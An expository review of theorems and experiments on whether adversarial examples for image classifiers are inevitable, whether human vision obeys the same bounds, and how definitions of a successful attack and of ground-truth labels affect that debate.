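In the second case, every value stays in half of its range. For a CIFAR-10 class spread evenly over the part of the cube that remains, U is $2^{3072}$, a number with 925 digits. The formula then gives no restriction at all until

$$\pi\varepsilon^2+\ln(2\pi\varepsilon)\;=\;3072\,\ln 2\;\approx\;2129,\qquad\text{so}\quad \varepsilon\approx 26.$$

Two images of pure static are typically a distance of 22.6 apart. An attacker allowed a change of length 26 can usually replace the picture with an unrelated one, so a guarantee that applies only to changes of at least that length is worthless.

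Photographs don't keep every value in half of its range, but their neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, which also confines a class to a small part of the cube. U for a class of photographs is therefore almost certainly at least 130,000, and a proof that humans are robust at ε = 1.74 would only confirm this.

A large U does not show that photographs are safe. Suppose low-contrast static, in which every value lies between 0.25 and 0.75, is divided evenly among ten classes. Each class has a U of $10\times 2^{3072}$, so the formula gives no restriction. But doubling the contrast turns these images into ordinary static that fills the whole cube, where a change of length 1.74 is enough to attack almost every image in at least nine of the ten classes. A change of half that length, 0.87, therefore does the same to the low-contrast images. Squeezing all the classes into a small part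 of the cube makes them easier to attack, because it also brings the borders between them closer.

### Enlarged digits

Shafahi and colleagues proved something similar about the number of pixels. Researchers had noticed that networks for large photographs are easier to fool than networks for small images of digits, and many concluded that high dimension itself is the cause. To test this, Shafahi and colleagues enlarged the MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of $b\times b$ identical pixels. With $b=2$, a digit grows from 784 values to 3,136 but looks the same.

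By their theorem, if every classifier of the small digits has adversarial examples of ℓ2 size $\varepsilon$ for a given share of a class, then every classifier of the enlarged digits has them at size $b\varepsilon$ for at least the same share, and the converse also holds. The ℓ2 length of the image also grows by a factor of $b$, so the attack is as large relative to the image as it was before the enlargement.

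An attacker who has a change for the small digit can copy each altered value into the matching block of the large image. Each value then appears $b^2$ times, which multiplies the length of the change by $\sqrt{b^2}=b$. A defender who has a robust classifier for small digits can average each block of the large image and classify the result. Averaging shrinks any change to the large image by a factor of at least $b$, so a change of length $b\varepsilon$ is reduced to a length of at most $\varepsilon$ before classification.

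Their experiments agree with this only for adversarially trained networks. An ordinary network became much easier to fool as the digits grew, which must be due to the training, since the theorem rules out any change in the underlying limit. With adversarial training, the network withstood changes twice as large at 56 by 56 pixels as at 28 by 28, and twice as large again at 112 by 112.

People see scenes in far more detail than 3,072 numbers can hold, but that detail is no reason to expect them to be either vulnerable or robust. By the cube theorem, if U stayed at 10 as images grew, the attack needed would become smaller and smaller relative to the image. But U changes when the digits are enlarged. Their pixels come in identical blocks, so the images fill none of the larger cube's volume and U is, strictly speaking, infinite. The enlarged digits are still exactly as vulnerable as the small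 ones, so an infinite U does not imply robustness.

Shafahi and colleagues think complexity makes a set of images hard to defend, because classes with more internal variety spread out more and so have a smaller U. As evidence, they compared digits at 56 by 56 pixels with CIFAR-10, which has almost the same number of values per image and also ten classes. The CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. But the comparison was between trained networks, and nobody measured U. The result could also mean that robust classifiers of complicated photographs exist but are harder to learn. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) favours that explanation ("we just struggle to learn robust classifiers that generalize well") and attributes much of the difficulty to the amount of training data.

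### Packed, and apart from each other

Pal and colleagues proved one theorem about what must be true of images for a robust classifier to exist, and another about what would be sufficient.

The necessary condition is that some class be packed into a tiny volume. Scale the images so that they all fit in a ball of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions, and suppose that some classifier errs on at most a share δ of them under attacks of ℓ2 size ε. Then at least one class has a share of at least 1 − δ of its images in a set whose volume is at most

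$$C\,e^{-n\varepsilon},$$

where $C$ is the volume of the region that the classifier assigns to that class. The proof works like peeling an orange. Safe images lie deeper than ε inside their region, so they are in what remains after one peels off a layer of thickness ε. In high dimensions nearly all the volume is in the peel. With $n=3{,}072$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, at most 5 parts in 100 trillion remain.

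Pal and colleagues use this theorem to reconcile the inevitability results with human vision. They reason that because people are robust, natural images must be packed, and the earlier theorems don't cover packed images. They first write that natural images "might be" packed, and a few lines later that "we now know" it. The theorem doesn't justify this added certainty. It is another form of the conditional at the start of the counterexample argument, so the existence of a robust classifier still has to be established separately. People are one candidate, and Pal and colleagues also point to networks with mathematically certified robustness, which achieve non-trivial guarantees on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

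Two classes could be packed into the same small region, as in the low-contrast static, so small volume alone doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier exists. Their second theorem therefore adds a condition about distance. If each class has nearly all of its images in a set of its own, and very few of its images are within 2ε of another class's set, then a robust classifier exists. It assigns to each class all the images within ε of that class's set, with some care where these enlarged sets overlap.

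Pal and colleagues illustrate this on a sphere of radius 1. Half of all images belong to a class concentrated within 0.1 of one point, and the other class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The density of the concentrated class has no upper limit near that point, so the sphere version of the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues does not guarantee adversarial examples here. Pal and colleagues put the border between the classes at distance 0.1 from the point. Moving it out to 0.5 makes it much more robust. In 3,072 dimensions almost none of the evenly spread class lies near the new border, and this gap between the classes lets the border withstand changes of up to 0.4 on almost every image of either class.

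Pal and colleagues add that none of this invalidates the earlier theorems, which hold for images that are spread out enough. They do criticize theorems like that of Mahloujifar and colleagues, which start from a classifier that makes a few errors. People make errors too, such as taking a badly written 5 for a 6, yet they seem very robust to small ℓ2 changes. Pal and colleagues think this "points to a slack in the analysis", but a false assumption would be a more exact explanation. The theorem holds in any space where measure concentrates, and Mahloujifar and colleagues left open whether real images form such a space. If people are as robust as they seem, real images do not form one.

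### Measured distances between classes

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured whether images of different classes have empty space between them. They used four datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and a subset of the ImageNet classes. For every training and test image, they found the nearest training image with a different label, measuring distance in ℓ∞. They then compared the smallest distances with the perturbation sizes that researchers normally use.

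| Dataset | Smallest distance between training images with different labels | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image with a different label | Usual ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

Yang and colleagues excluded a few duplicates and very noisy pictures from the last two datasets. In every row the distance is at least three times the usual ε. They also proved that if every two classes are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier that assigns each image to the nearest class makes no errors under any change of size up to $r$. After such a change, an image is at most $r$ from its own class and at least $r$ from every other. The two results suggest that networks could be both robust and accurate on these datasets.

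However, the measurements cover only samples of the classes that the theorem is about, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. They grant that some dogs may look like cats, but they expect such pictures to be rare because none appeared in the test sets.

That inference is weak in high dimensions, as images of static show. If 50,000 of them were each labeled "bright" or "dark" by average value, the smallest ℓ∞ distance between a bright image and a dark one would be about 0.92, more than four times the figure for CIFAR-10. Yet the two classes touch, and moving every value by about 0.005 changes the label of a typical image. An ℓ∞ distance is the largest of 3,072 differences, and two unrelated images almost always differ a lot in at least one value. Large distances between samples therefore don't show whether the border between classes is close to them.

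The same caution applies to networks' robustness on their own training data. Yang and colleagues found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 gave a robust accuracy of about 93% on the training images and 44% on the test images. They interpret this gap as a failure to generalise, which better methods might fix. They may be right, but a flexible enough classifier could also learn to resist small changes to each of 50,000 images of random static, and it would then do just as badly on new ones. Other researchers use samples to estimate how strongly the images in real datasets concentrate, and so how robust any classifier could be; *It Is All About Data* (2023) surveys this work.

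### How much people add to what the theorists conceded

The counterexample argument relies on an exception that Shafahi and colleagues had already named, an extremely large U. They noted that U is infinite if photographs lie on a low-dimensional surface within the cube, but that adding a little random noise to every value thickens the surface, so that their argument applies to some extent again. The noise helps very little, because a trillion photographs, each with noise of up to 8/255 on every value, still fill so little of the cube that U exceeds $10^{3600}$. The formula then gives no restriction until ε is about 52, close to the cube's full diagonal of 55.4.

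The argument against the cube theorem therefore does not need evidence from human vision, because the images alone show that U is large.

Human vision could do more to challenge the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues, which doesn't involve U. It applies to images on a thin surface as long as the generator is smooth. For CIFAR-10, they estimated that any classifier's answer can be changed on a quarter of the images by altering each image by at most a tenth of its ℓ2 length. If people kept their answers on 90% of the images under the worst changes of that size, the estimate would be wrong for real photographs because of an error in the generator or its measured smoothness, which calculating U couldn't reveal.

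A robust person would also show that the classes have room between them, which the distances between samples leave open. If someone labels nearly all photographs correctly under every change of a given size, then hardly any photograph lies within that distance of the person's borders. By the orange-peel theorem, at least one class would also be tightly packed. That would be a substantial fact about the visual world, and it would hold for machines as much as for people.

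Human vision would still show only that a robust classifier exists, which leaves open whether one can be found. Degwekar and colleagues describe tasks in which the first bit of each input is the label and the remaining bits hide the same label in coded form. Reading the first bit gives perfect accuracy until an attacker flips it. After that, only someone with a secret key can recover the label, and learning to do so from examples amounts to breaking a code. Degwekar and colleagues would be very surprised if photographs contained anything like a cipher, so they are hopeful that a robust classifier of natural images can be found if one exists.

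This argument depends on people being robust to the worst ℓ2 changes of the relevant size, not only to the changes that fool networks. Those who make the argument mostly treat this as obvious because, as Degwekar and colleagues put it, humans "seem to be" robust. Someone who doubts it can accept every theorem in the dispute and still draw the opposite conclusion.

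## The case that human vision obeys the same bounds

Zheng Dai and David Gifford of MIT conclude that human vision is subject to the same bounds. Their 2021 paper, *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, proves a theorem that assumes nothing about photographs and holds for any division of all possible images into classes, including the division a person would make. The argument from human robustness works by rejecting an assumption about images, so it does not apply to this theorem. People must therefore be vulnerable too, in the theorem's sense of the word. A peer-reviewed version appeared at ICLR in 2023 as *Fundamental limits on the robustness of image classifiers*.

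### Counting images instead of measuring volume

Each value in an ordinary digital image has only 256 levels, so one can count the possible images. There are $256^{150{,}528}$ possible colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, a number with about 362,500 digits. A class is the set of all images that the classifier gives the same label.

Dai and Gifford call a class "interesting" if it contains at least one image and at most half of all possible images. At most one class can contain more than half, and it would consist largely of static. The limit also excludes a trivial kind of robustness. Pal and colleagues mention a classifier that calls every picture "dog". Altering a picture never changes its answer, and it is right 95% of the time if 95% of the pictures show dogs. Its only class contains every image, so the class is not interesting.

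The proof treats the images as points in a graph. Two images are neighbours if they differ in exactly one value, so the number of steps between any two images is the number of values that differ, or the ℓ0 size of the change. With four pixels that are each black or white, there are 16 images, and each has four neighbours. Five of the 16 are within one step of the all-black image (counting the all-black image itself), and 11 are within two steps.

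In graphs of this kind, any set that isn't already large grows quickly when one adds its neighbours. L. H. Harper published a lower bound on this growth in 1999. It is related to the isoperimetric inequalities behind the 2018 theorems, and Dai and Gifford use it to derive a contradiction. Let $n$ be the side of the image in pixels, $h$ the number of colour values per pixel and $c$ any positive number.

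1. Call an image safe if no change to $2+c\sqrt{h}\,n$ or fewer values takes it out of its class.
2. Suppose that at least a share $2e^{-2c^2}$ of an interesting class is safe.
3. Start with the safe images and add every image within $2+c\sqrt{h}\,n$ steps of them. By the definition of "safe", all the added images belong to the same class.
4. By Harper's limit, the set has now grown by a factor of more than $\tfrac12 e^{2c^2}$. That makes it larger than the class that contains it, which is impossible.

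For a 224 by 224 colour image and $c=1.5$, the two quantities are

$$2+1.5\times\sqrt{3}\times 224\;\approx\;584\qquad\text{and}\qquad 2e^{-4.5}\;\approx\;0.022.$$

So in any interesting class, all but about 2.2% of the images can be moved to another class by changing at most 584 of their 150,528 values, or 0.4%. If we count whole pixels instead, changing 338 of the 50,176 is enough.

Dai and Gifford prove a separate bound for ℓ2. For the same 2.2%, it gives a perturbation length of about 6.0, while two images of pure static are typically 158 apart. The usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 allows perturbations about twice as long, up to 12.2 at this image size.

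The number of changes needed grows with the side of the image, while the number of values grows with its area. At 2,240 by 2,240 pixels, changing about 5,800 values, or 0.04% of them, would be enough. No theorem about all classifiers can improve on this growth rate, as Dai and Gifford show with a classifier that sorts images into bright and dark by their average value. On 224 by 224 images, at least half of its dark images keep their label under any change to 46 values. By the theorem, no interesting class can have half its images keep their label under every change to 325 values.

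The result is also much stronger than the ℓ0 theorem of Shafahi and colleagues. The 2.2% figure applies to every interesting class, however small. For a class spread evenly over half of the cube, the theorem's formula would allow up to 41% of the images to survive 584 changes, and it gives no guarantee once U exceeds 5.

### A person, a monitor and a memory

To apply the theorem to people, Dai and Gifford add a list of labels and a memory to the room with a person and a monitor. If an image has come up before, the room repeats the answer stored in the memory. If not, the monitor shows the image, the person picks one label or none, and the memory stores the choice. The same image therefore always gets the same answer, so the room divides all possible images into classes, as the theorem requires.

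The memory makes the room a poor model of human vision, though, because it makes every wrong button press permanent. A 224 by 224 photograph has about 38 million neighbours that differ from it in a single value. If the person slips once in every million answers, about 38 of those neighbours would have a wrong label, and an attacker would only have to change one value to exploit a slip. Labelling each image with the answer that the person would give most often avoids such accidents, and the theorem applies equally well to that rule.

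Dai and Gifford then assume that at least half of all possible images get no label, which is safe because almost all of them look like static. The labelled images together then form an interesting class, so for nearly all of them, changing at most 584 values can remove the label. If the list of labels is long enough, the labelled images are the ones that mean something to a person. Dai and Gifford conclude that a tiny change can erase the meaning of most meaningful images. They add that this meaning must also come from a tiny change, since adding the erased part back restores it.

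### The parachute

If human vision is this sensitive, people should have noticed. Dai and Gifford think they have, because line drawings are changes of this kind. The length of a pen stroke across a picture grows with the picture's width, as does the number of changes in the theorem. A line one pixel wide and 338 pixels long is about one and a half times the width of a 224-pixel picture, which is long enough to draw a simple outline. They illustrate this by laying a drawing of a parachute over a photograph and over random static, and the viewer sees a parachute in both.

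They conclude from this that no computer vision system can be robust to all small changes, and that one aligned with human vision "ought not be robust" to them, because people aren't. They suggest training machines on the small changes that people respond to.

For drawings this is plainly right, since a network that overlooked the parachute would be missing something in the picture. But it doesn't justify a network's mistaking a panda for a gibbon, because people don't respond to the change that caused the mistake. Dai and Gifford acknowledge this mismatch and note that even methods meant to align networks with human vision don't remove it entirely. Their theorem implies that most images in every interesting class are close to a border for both people and networks, but the borders can be in different places.

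Dai and Gifford say that drawings also fit the ℓ2 bound less well. A drawing that turns 338 pixels from black to white has an ℓ2 length of 31.8, about five times the bound of 6.0. A fainter drawing that changes each value in those pixels by 48 of the 255 steps would just fit. But with many more brightness levels, the bound drops to 3 for images of every size, and a drawing of that length would be very faint on a large picture. They leave the ℓ2 case open, mentioning only that people are very sensitive to certain small cues and citing a study of people who see faces in toast.

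The illustration also shows something about people that doesn't follow from the theorem. The theorem implies that most labelled images have *some* image outside their class nearby, but not that static, or a photograph of something else, has a parachute nearby. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino et al., 2026) extends the geometric argument to attacks that aim at a chosen class, but the extension needs assumptions about how much of the space each class fills. The images that people would call parachutes fill almost none of it.

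### Which images the theorem counts

The more serious problem is that the theorem's "all but 2.2%" is a share of all arrays of pixel values in a class, counted equally whether or not anyone would ever take such a picture.

If every value in a photograph of a parachute moves at random by up to 10 steps, the picture becomes slightly grainy, and there are about $10^{199{,}000}$ such versions. With moves of up to 20 steps, the parachute is still easy to recognise, and there are more than $10^{242{,}000}$ versions. The number of recognisable versions keeps rising until the noise is so heavy that people no longer see a parachute. A typical labelled image is therefore probably one that a person can barely make out, so it is unsurprising that a small change can move it into "no label". All the photographs ever taken, along with their slightly grainy versions, fit easily into the 2.2% that the theorem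 exempts.

A classifier can even satisfy the theorem and be completely robust on photographs. Suppose it gives each photograph's label to every image in a ball of ℓ2 radius 25 around it, and gives no label to anything else. Changing 584 values moves an image an ℓ2 distance of at most 24.2, so it can never alter a photograph's label. The theorem still holds because, in 150,528 dimensions, nearly all the images in such a ball lie so close to its surface that changing a single value can push them out.

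This construction requires photographs with different labels to be more than 50 apart. Unrelated scenes usually are, but an empty sky and the same sky with a distant parachute are not. Still, the construction shows that someone could obey Dai and Gifford's theorem and withstand every change of this size on any photograph that has no differently labeled photograph within 50 of it.

Measurements suggest that photographs make up an even smaller share of all possible images as image size grows. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues compared high-resolution photographs shrunk to a series of smaller sizes. As the number of pixels increased, each class became more tightly packed and its volume fell exponentially. They see this as a problem for theorems that require classes to be spread out, such as that of Shafahi and colleagues. The theorem of Dai and Gifford has no such requirement, but for the same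 reason its guarantee does not cover the packed part of the space where the photographs are.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also found that networks became easier to attack as the resolution rose, including networks hardened against attack. This seems to match what the theorem would predict, but they leave open whether the cause is geometry, the images or the design of the networks, and a theorem that exempts every photograph can't settle the question.

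A label is also a coarse summary of what a person sees, and Dai and Gifford point out that their theorem covers only such hard decisions. If a change to an image moves someone from leaning 51% towards "parachute" to 49%, their label switches without their seeing anything very different. If most labelled images are barely recognisable, many of the changes that the theorem guarantees may switch labels in this way.

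### "Don't know"

The classifier with balls of radius 25 uses the "don't know" escape that Shafahi and colleagues considered. Their objection applies to it because an attacker can still push images into the unlabelled region. The escape works only if one considers declining to answer harmless.

Dai and Gifford's unlabelled images correspond to a "don't know" class in human vision, which contains nearly all images. For the labelled images as a whole, the theorem guarantees only that most can be pushed into this class. That is far less than making a person see a crocodile, as Wichmann and Geirhos ask. A small change is enough only for images near the edge of a labelled region. If photographs lie well inside the regions that people recognise, as in the classifier with balls of radius 25, even making a person say "don't know" could take a large change.

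The drawn parachute comes closer to the standard of Wichmann and Geirhos, because one can draw it on any photograph and can choose to draw a crocodile instead. But the change is not tiny, as they require, since a black line on a white background changes some pixel values by 1, a hundred times their limit. Dai and Gifford acknowledge this, saying that their interpretation concerns changes that are "clearly visible to humans despite being small".

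The theorem refutes one version of the claim that people are robust, that no small change ever affects what they see, but few people would have defended that version, since everyone can read a pencil sketch. The theorem doesn't settle whether small changes can mislead people about ordinary photographs, though some experiments suggest they can. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) reports that people's answers were "massively disrupted" by small ℓ2 changes computed on networks trained to resist attack. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues found attacked CIFAR-10 images that fool people as well as networks, so that the original label no longer fits. But a person who says "parachute" because someone has drawn one is describing the picture correctly, and the same might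 be true of subtler changes that alter what an image depicts.

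## What counts as a mistake when people supply the right answers

Drawing a parachute on a photograph changes what people say about it, but it doesn't fool them. To show that a change has fooled someone, we need to compare their answer with a correct one, and for photographs the correct answer almost always comes from people. *Adversarial Gain* (2018) points out that image datasets record what people perceive rather than a verified truth. If the correct label is whatever people say, people cannot be wrong, so they are robust by definition.

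Some definitions of an adversarial example leave little or no room for human error. *MagNet* (Meng, 2017), a proposal for defending networks, equates the correct label with "human's prevailing judgment", so an adversarial example is an artificial image on which a classifier disagrees with that judgment. Under this definition, a person can be wrong only by disagreeing with the majority. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) interprets the correct label as the one a human would give, and it counts an altered image as adversarial only if its correct label is the same as the original's. No image could then be adversarial for a person, as with the human "oracle" of Wang and colleagues.

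### One cat, three definitions

Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a cat to make it look like a dog. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions of a successful attack in the literature. All of them look at the viewer's answer to the altered picture, but they compare it with different things. Write $x$ for the original picture, $x'$ for the altered one, $h$ for the viewer's answer and $c$ for the correct label:

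- Prediction change, $h(x')\neq h(x)$: the viewer's answer differs from his or her answer to the original.
- Corrupted instance, $h(x')\neq c(x)$: the answer differs from the correct label of the original.
- Error region, $h(x')\neq c(x')$: the answer is wrong about the altered picture itself.

Whether the attack on the cat picture succeeds depends on the definition, on the viewer's two answers and on what the altered picture really shows:

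| Answer to the original | Answer to the altered picture | What the altered picture shows | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | dog | a cat | success | success | success |
| cat | dog | a dog | success | success | failure |
| cat | cat | a dog | failure | failure | success |
| dog | dog | a cat | failure | success | success |

The definitions agree if the viewer was right about the original and the change was too small to alter what the picture shows. Most work on networks assumes both conditions, so the choice of definition rarely matters there. It matters in work on human vision because the second condition is in dispute.

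The third row may look odd, since the viewer's answer never changed. Diochnos and colleagues studied a simple task in which such cases dominate. The inputs are random strings of 0s and 1s, and a rule answers "yes" if certain bits are all 1. Suppose the correct rule depends on five bits, and a program has learned a rule that depends on those five and 15 others. The learned rule is wrong on only about 3% of strings. To change its answer, an attacker has to flip 10 bits on average, because about half of its 20 bits are 0 and all of them must become 1. To make its answer wrong, the attacker needs only 2.5 flips on average, because setting the five relevant bits to 1 makes "yes" the correct answer while the learned rule still gives "no". The learned rule therefore looks four times as robust by the prediction-change definition as by the error-region definition.

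Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition because it is the only one of the three that guarantees that the classifier gets the altered input wrong. They also note that a classifier identical to the truth has no error region, so its robustness is infinite. The circular argument puts a person in the place of both $h$ and $c$, which makes that person infinitely robust by definition. The other two definitions avoid this circularity. Under both, a person who calls the original picture a cat and the altered one a dog is vulnerable, even if people's answers are defined as correct.

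### What the theorems imply about a person

Fawzi and colleagues use the prediction-change definition, and Dai and Gifford's theorem is also about images that leave their class. If the theorems' assumptions hold, most images have a close neighbour to which a person would give a different answer. Neither theorem implies that either answer is wrong. Anyone who sorts pictures into cats and dogs must have a boundary between the two, and can be right about the pictures on both sides of it.

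Dohmatob, like Shafahi and colleagues, compares the answer with the class of the original image, as in the corrupted-instance definition. For a person who classifies the original correctly, this is equivalent to checking whether the answer changes. It also has the same weakness, so a perfect classifier of the ten classes that fill the cube counts as attackable on almost every image.

The theorems of Gilmer and colleagues, Mahloujifar and colleagues, and Diochnos and colleagues concern inputs that a classifier actually gets wrong. For strings of 10,000 random bits, Diochnos and colleagues prove that changing about 117 bits is enough to raise any classifier's error rate from 1% to 50%, and changing about 234 is enough to raise it to 99%. But these theorems require a classifier that already makes errors. A person makes none if people's answers define the truth, so the theorems apply to people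 only if the correct answers come from somewhere else.

So the two sides can both be right despite appearing to disagree. Dai and Gifford conclude that people are vulnerable, meaning that small changes alter people's answers. Others who call human robustness obvious often mean that people rarely misdescribe what is in front of them. A person could switch from "cat" to "dog" after a small change and be correct both times.

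The circularity objection therefore damages the argument from human vision less than it first seems to. Against the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues, that argument needs only the claim that people's answers stay the same under small changes to a picture. A tester can check this by showing people the original picture and the changed one, without knowing the right answer for either. The claim does need testing, because robustness that holds by definition is error-region robustness, which no theorem about changed answers rules out.

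### The unhurried viewer

Elsayed and colleagues wanted to find out whether people make mistakes, so they needed a standard that people could fail. Their definition of an adversarial example therefore requires a mistake rather than a departure from human judgment. For example, a program that tests whether numbers are prime should give the mathematically correct answer, not the one people would guess in a hurry. The researcher who coined the term "adversarial examples" takes the same view in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018). In object recognition, human labels may be the best approximation to the truth, but "human perception is not the definition of truth". Ideally, a machine would be harder to fool than a person.

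Elsayed and colleagues also allow visible changes, because nobody can change a person's answer without changing what the person perceives. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, objects that fooling people is less surprising when the change may be visible, because one can enlarge it until people make the desired mistake. The objection is fair unless something other than invisibility limits the change.

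Elsayed and colleagues judge people's answers against those of a viewer with unlimited time. In their main conditions, they altered pixel values by up to 32 of the 255 steps, four times the usual limit. People can see such a change on a screen, but Elsayed and colleagues judged it too small to alter the answer of someone with unlimited time to look. They therefore used the label people had given the unaltered photograph as the correct label for the altered one. The people they tested saw the picture for only a fraction of a second. The correct label still comes from human judgment, but not from these hurried viewers, so their answers can be wrong.

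Their evidence that unhurried viewers keep the original label is fairly informal. They invite readers to check the printed pictures. They also surveyed 13 participants by email after the experiment about one altered picture of a spider that hurried viewers often took for a snake.

This standard can't test unhurried viewers. Elsayed and colleagues published an altered cat picture that looks like a dog even after a long look, though they left it out of their experiment. The original already resembled a dog somewhat. If an unhurried viewer calls the altered version a dog, the attacker may have fooled the viewer or may have produced a picture of a dog. Collecting more human labels can't settle which happened, either here or with the attacked CIFAR-10 images that people mislabel. Elsayed and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who wants to fool people without a time limit will need "a better ground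 truth signal than visual labeling by humans".

Wichmann and Geirhos avoid the problem by making the change tiny. They note that with a large enough ε, an attacker could simply replace the bananas with a crocodile, which would fool nobody. It is hard to believe that a change of 0.01 per pixel value could turn a picture of bananas into a picture of anything else, so a viewer who said "crocodile" would surely be wrong. But a small perturbation does not always guarantee that the right answer stays the same. Borji notes that removing a few important edges can change what people see in a picture while changing it little in ℓ2 or ℓ0, and that a slight rotation people hardly notice can be a large change in these norms.

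### Truth from outside the picture

Borji would take the correct answers from experts or accurate physical measurements, not from the average person. Expert labels allow ordinary viewers to be wrong, but not the experts themselves. Measurements could show that everyone is wrong. *Adversarial Gain* mentions "the dress", a photograph that spread online in 2015 because some people saw a blue and black dress and others saw a white and gold one. The real dress was blue and black, so the people who saw white and gold were wrong. The photograph is a poor adversarial example, since nobody designed it to mislead and the effect is specific to one unusual picture. But it shows that people with plenty of time to look can still be wrong by a standard that doesn't depend on their own answers.

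The obvious standard for labelling an object is whatever was in front of the camera. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues suggesting that networks pick up patterns that people can't recognise but that help predict the labels of new, unaltered photographs. A network that used these patterns could be right about an animal that people misidentify, so it's unclear why human judgment should be the standard for such photographs.

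This standard is a problem because no change to the pixels can alter what was in front of the camera. If the attacker replaced the whole cat picture with a picture of a dog, "cat" would still be the correct label, and everyone who said "dog" would be wrong. The photographed scene determines the original's correct label, $c(x)$, but the error-region definition depends on the altered picture's correct label, $c(x')$, and that picture is no longer a photograph of any real scene. Elsayed and colleagues call it "philosophically difficult" to say what the true class of such an image is.

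With computer graphics, the correct label doesn't have to come from people, because an attacker can change the scene instead of the pixels. Wichmann and Geirhos describe experiments by Yamins and colleagues with 64 rendered objects, eight from each of eight categories, on photographic backgrounds. The object placed in each scene determines the label, whatever the angle or lighting. Another study they describe searched for viewpoints that mislead networks. Accuracy fell from between 70% and 80% on standard photographs to below 20% for most networks, while people seem to recognise the published examples easily.

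But rotating an object usually changes most of the pixels a lot, so these results don't bear on theorems about small changes. An attacker could search only for changes to the scene that barely affect the pixels, such as a slight shift in lighting or in the pattern on a surface. If unhurried viewers then misnamed the object, they would be wrong by a standard that doesn't depend on their answers. A critic could still say that the new pattern had made the object look like something else, and that the viewers had described its appearance correctly.

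Questions with computable answers avoid this difficulty. Whether the left half of an image is brighter on average than the right half can be calculated exactly from the pixels, for the altered image as well as the original. Similarly, 91 is provably not prime, because 7 × 13 = 91, no matter how many people think it is. All three definitions apply to people on such tasks without circularity. But the less the right answer depends on human judgment, the less the task resembles naming what a photograph shows, so someone who misjudges brightness or thinks 91 is prime might still be impossible to fool about whether a photograph shows a cat.

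### Using disagreement between people

In *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, Zhang and Evans (2021) still use human labels but don't assume that people agree. They wanted to estimate more realistically how robust a CIFAR-10 classifier could be. Earlier estimates used the error-region definition and looked for the set of images, of a given size, that grows least when enlarged by ε. A classifier that made mistakes on exactly that set would be the most robust one with that error rate.

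Such a set can be absurd. Zhang and Evans prove that when two classes form bell-shaped clouds, the set lies on the far side of one cloud, well away from the border between the classes. A classifier with those errors would fail on the easiest images and get every borderline case right, and no sensible training method would produce such a classifier. They therefore looked only at sets of images whose labels people find doubtful.

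To measure doubt, they used CIFAR-10H, a collection of labels from many people for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. If $\eta_y$ is the share of people who chose label $y$, and $c$ is the label in the original dataset, the label uncertainty of an image is

$$1-\eta_c+\max_{y\neq c}\eta_y .$$

Each image's score measures how far people's labels differ from the dataset's. If everyone agrees with the dataset, the score is 0. If 70% say "cat", 30% say "dog" and the dataset has "cat", it is 0.6. If everyone chooses the same label but the dataset has a different one, it is 2. More than 80% of the test images score below 0.1. The images that the best adversarially trained networks got wrong averaged between 0.17 and 0.23, compared with less than 0.1 for the whole test set, so these networks tended to fail where people disagree.

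Zhang and Evans then searched for the set that grows least among those with an average score of at least 0.17. For an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 and an error rate of at least 8%, they estimated that robust accuracy can't exceed about 82%. Without the condition on labels, the estimate was 90%. The best network at the time reached 66%, so disagreement between people accounts for a third of the gap between that network and the older 90% estimate.

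The true limit could be higher than 82%, because the search only tried sets of a particular shape and could have missed one that grows less. The limit also doesn't apply to a classifier that makes fewer errors, or one whose errors fall on images that people find clear. But a second experiment supports the link between doubtful labels and vulnerability. When Zhang and Evans let a network decline to answer on the 2% of images with the most doubtful labels, its robust accuracy rose from 59.5% to 60.4%. It would have risen by 1.2 points, the maximum possible, if the network had failed on every one of those images under attack.

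With many labellers, an individual or the dataset can be wrong, but the group as a whole still can't. Suppose an attacker altered a cat picture so that everyone called it a dog. If the official label were "cat", the picture's uncertainty would be 2, which Zhang and Evans interpret as a sign that the image is mislabelled. If the label were corrected to "dog", the uncertainty would be 0, the same as for a perfectly clear photograph of a dog.

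## Experiments with images shown for a fraction of a second

In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues tested whether perturbations designed to fool computer vision models also mislead people who see each picture for only about a fifteenth of a second. They took the labels given by unhurried viewers as correct, so the hurried viewers could all be wrong about a picture. Such a short glimpse causes mistakes even on unaltered photographs, which makes the test more sensitive. Someone who can study a photograph of a cat nearly always says "cat", even if a perturbation makes the cat look slightly more like a dog, so the answers don't reveal the perturbation's effect. A viewer who has only glimpsed the cat is often unsure, and the same perturbation can change the answer.

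### Ten networks behind a model of the eye

Earlier work had found that a perturbation is more likely to fool a network it wasn't designed for if it already fools several others. Elsayed and colleagues therefore designed perturbations to fool ten convolutional networks at once, hoping that these would also fool people.

Elsayed and colleagues used photographs from ImageNet and grouped its narrow classes, such as single breeds of dog, into six familiar ones. They paired these as cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. To get a cat classified as a dog, the attack changed the pixel values in steps of 2 grey levels, up to a limit of 32, to raise the combined probability that ten neural networks gave to "dog". The researchers kept only the pictures that fooled all ten networks.

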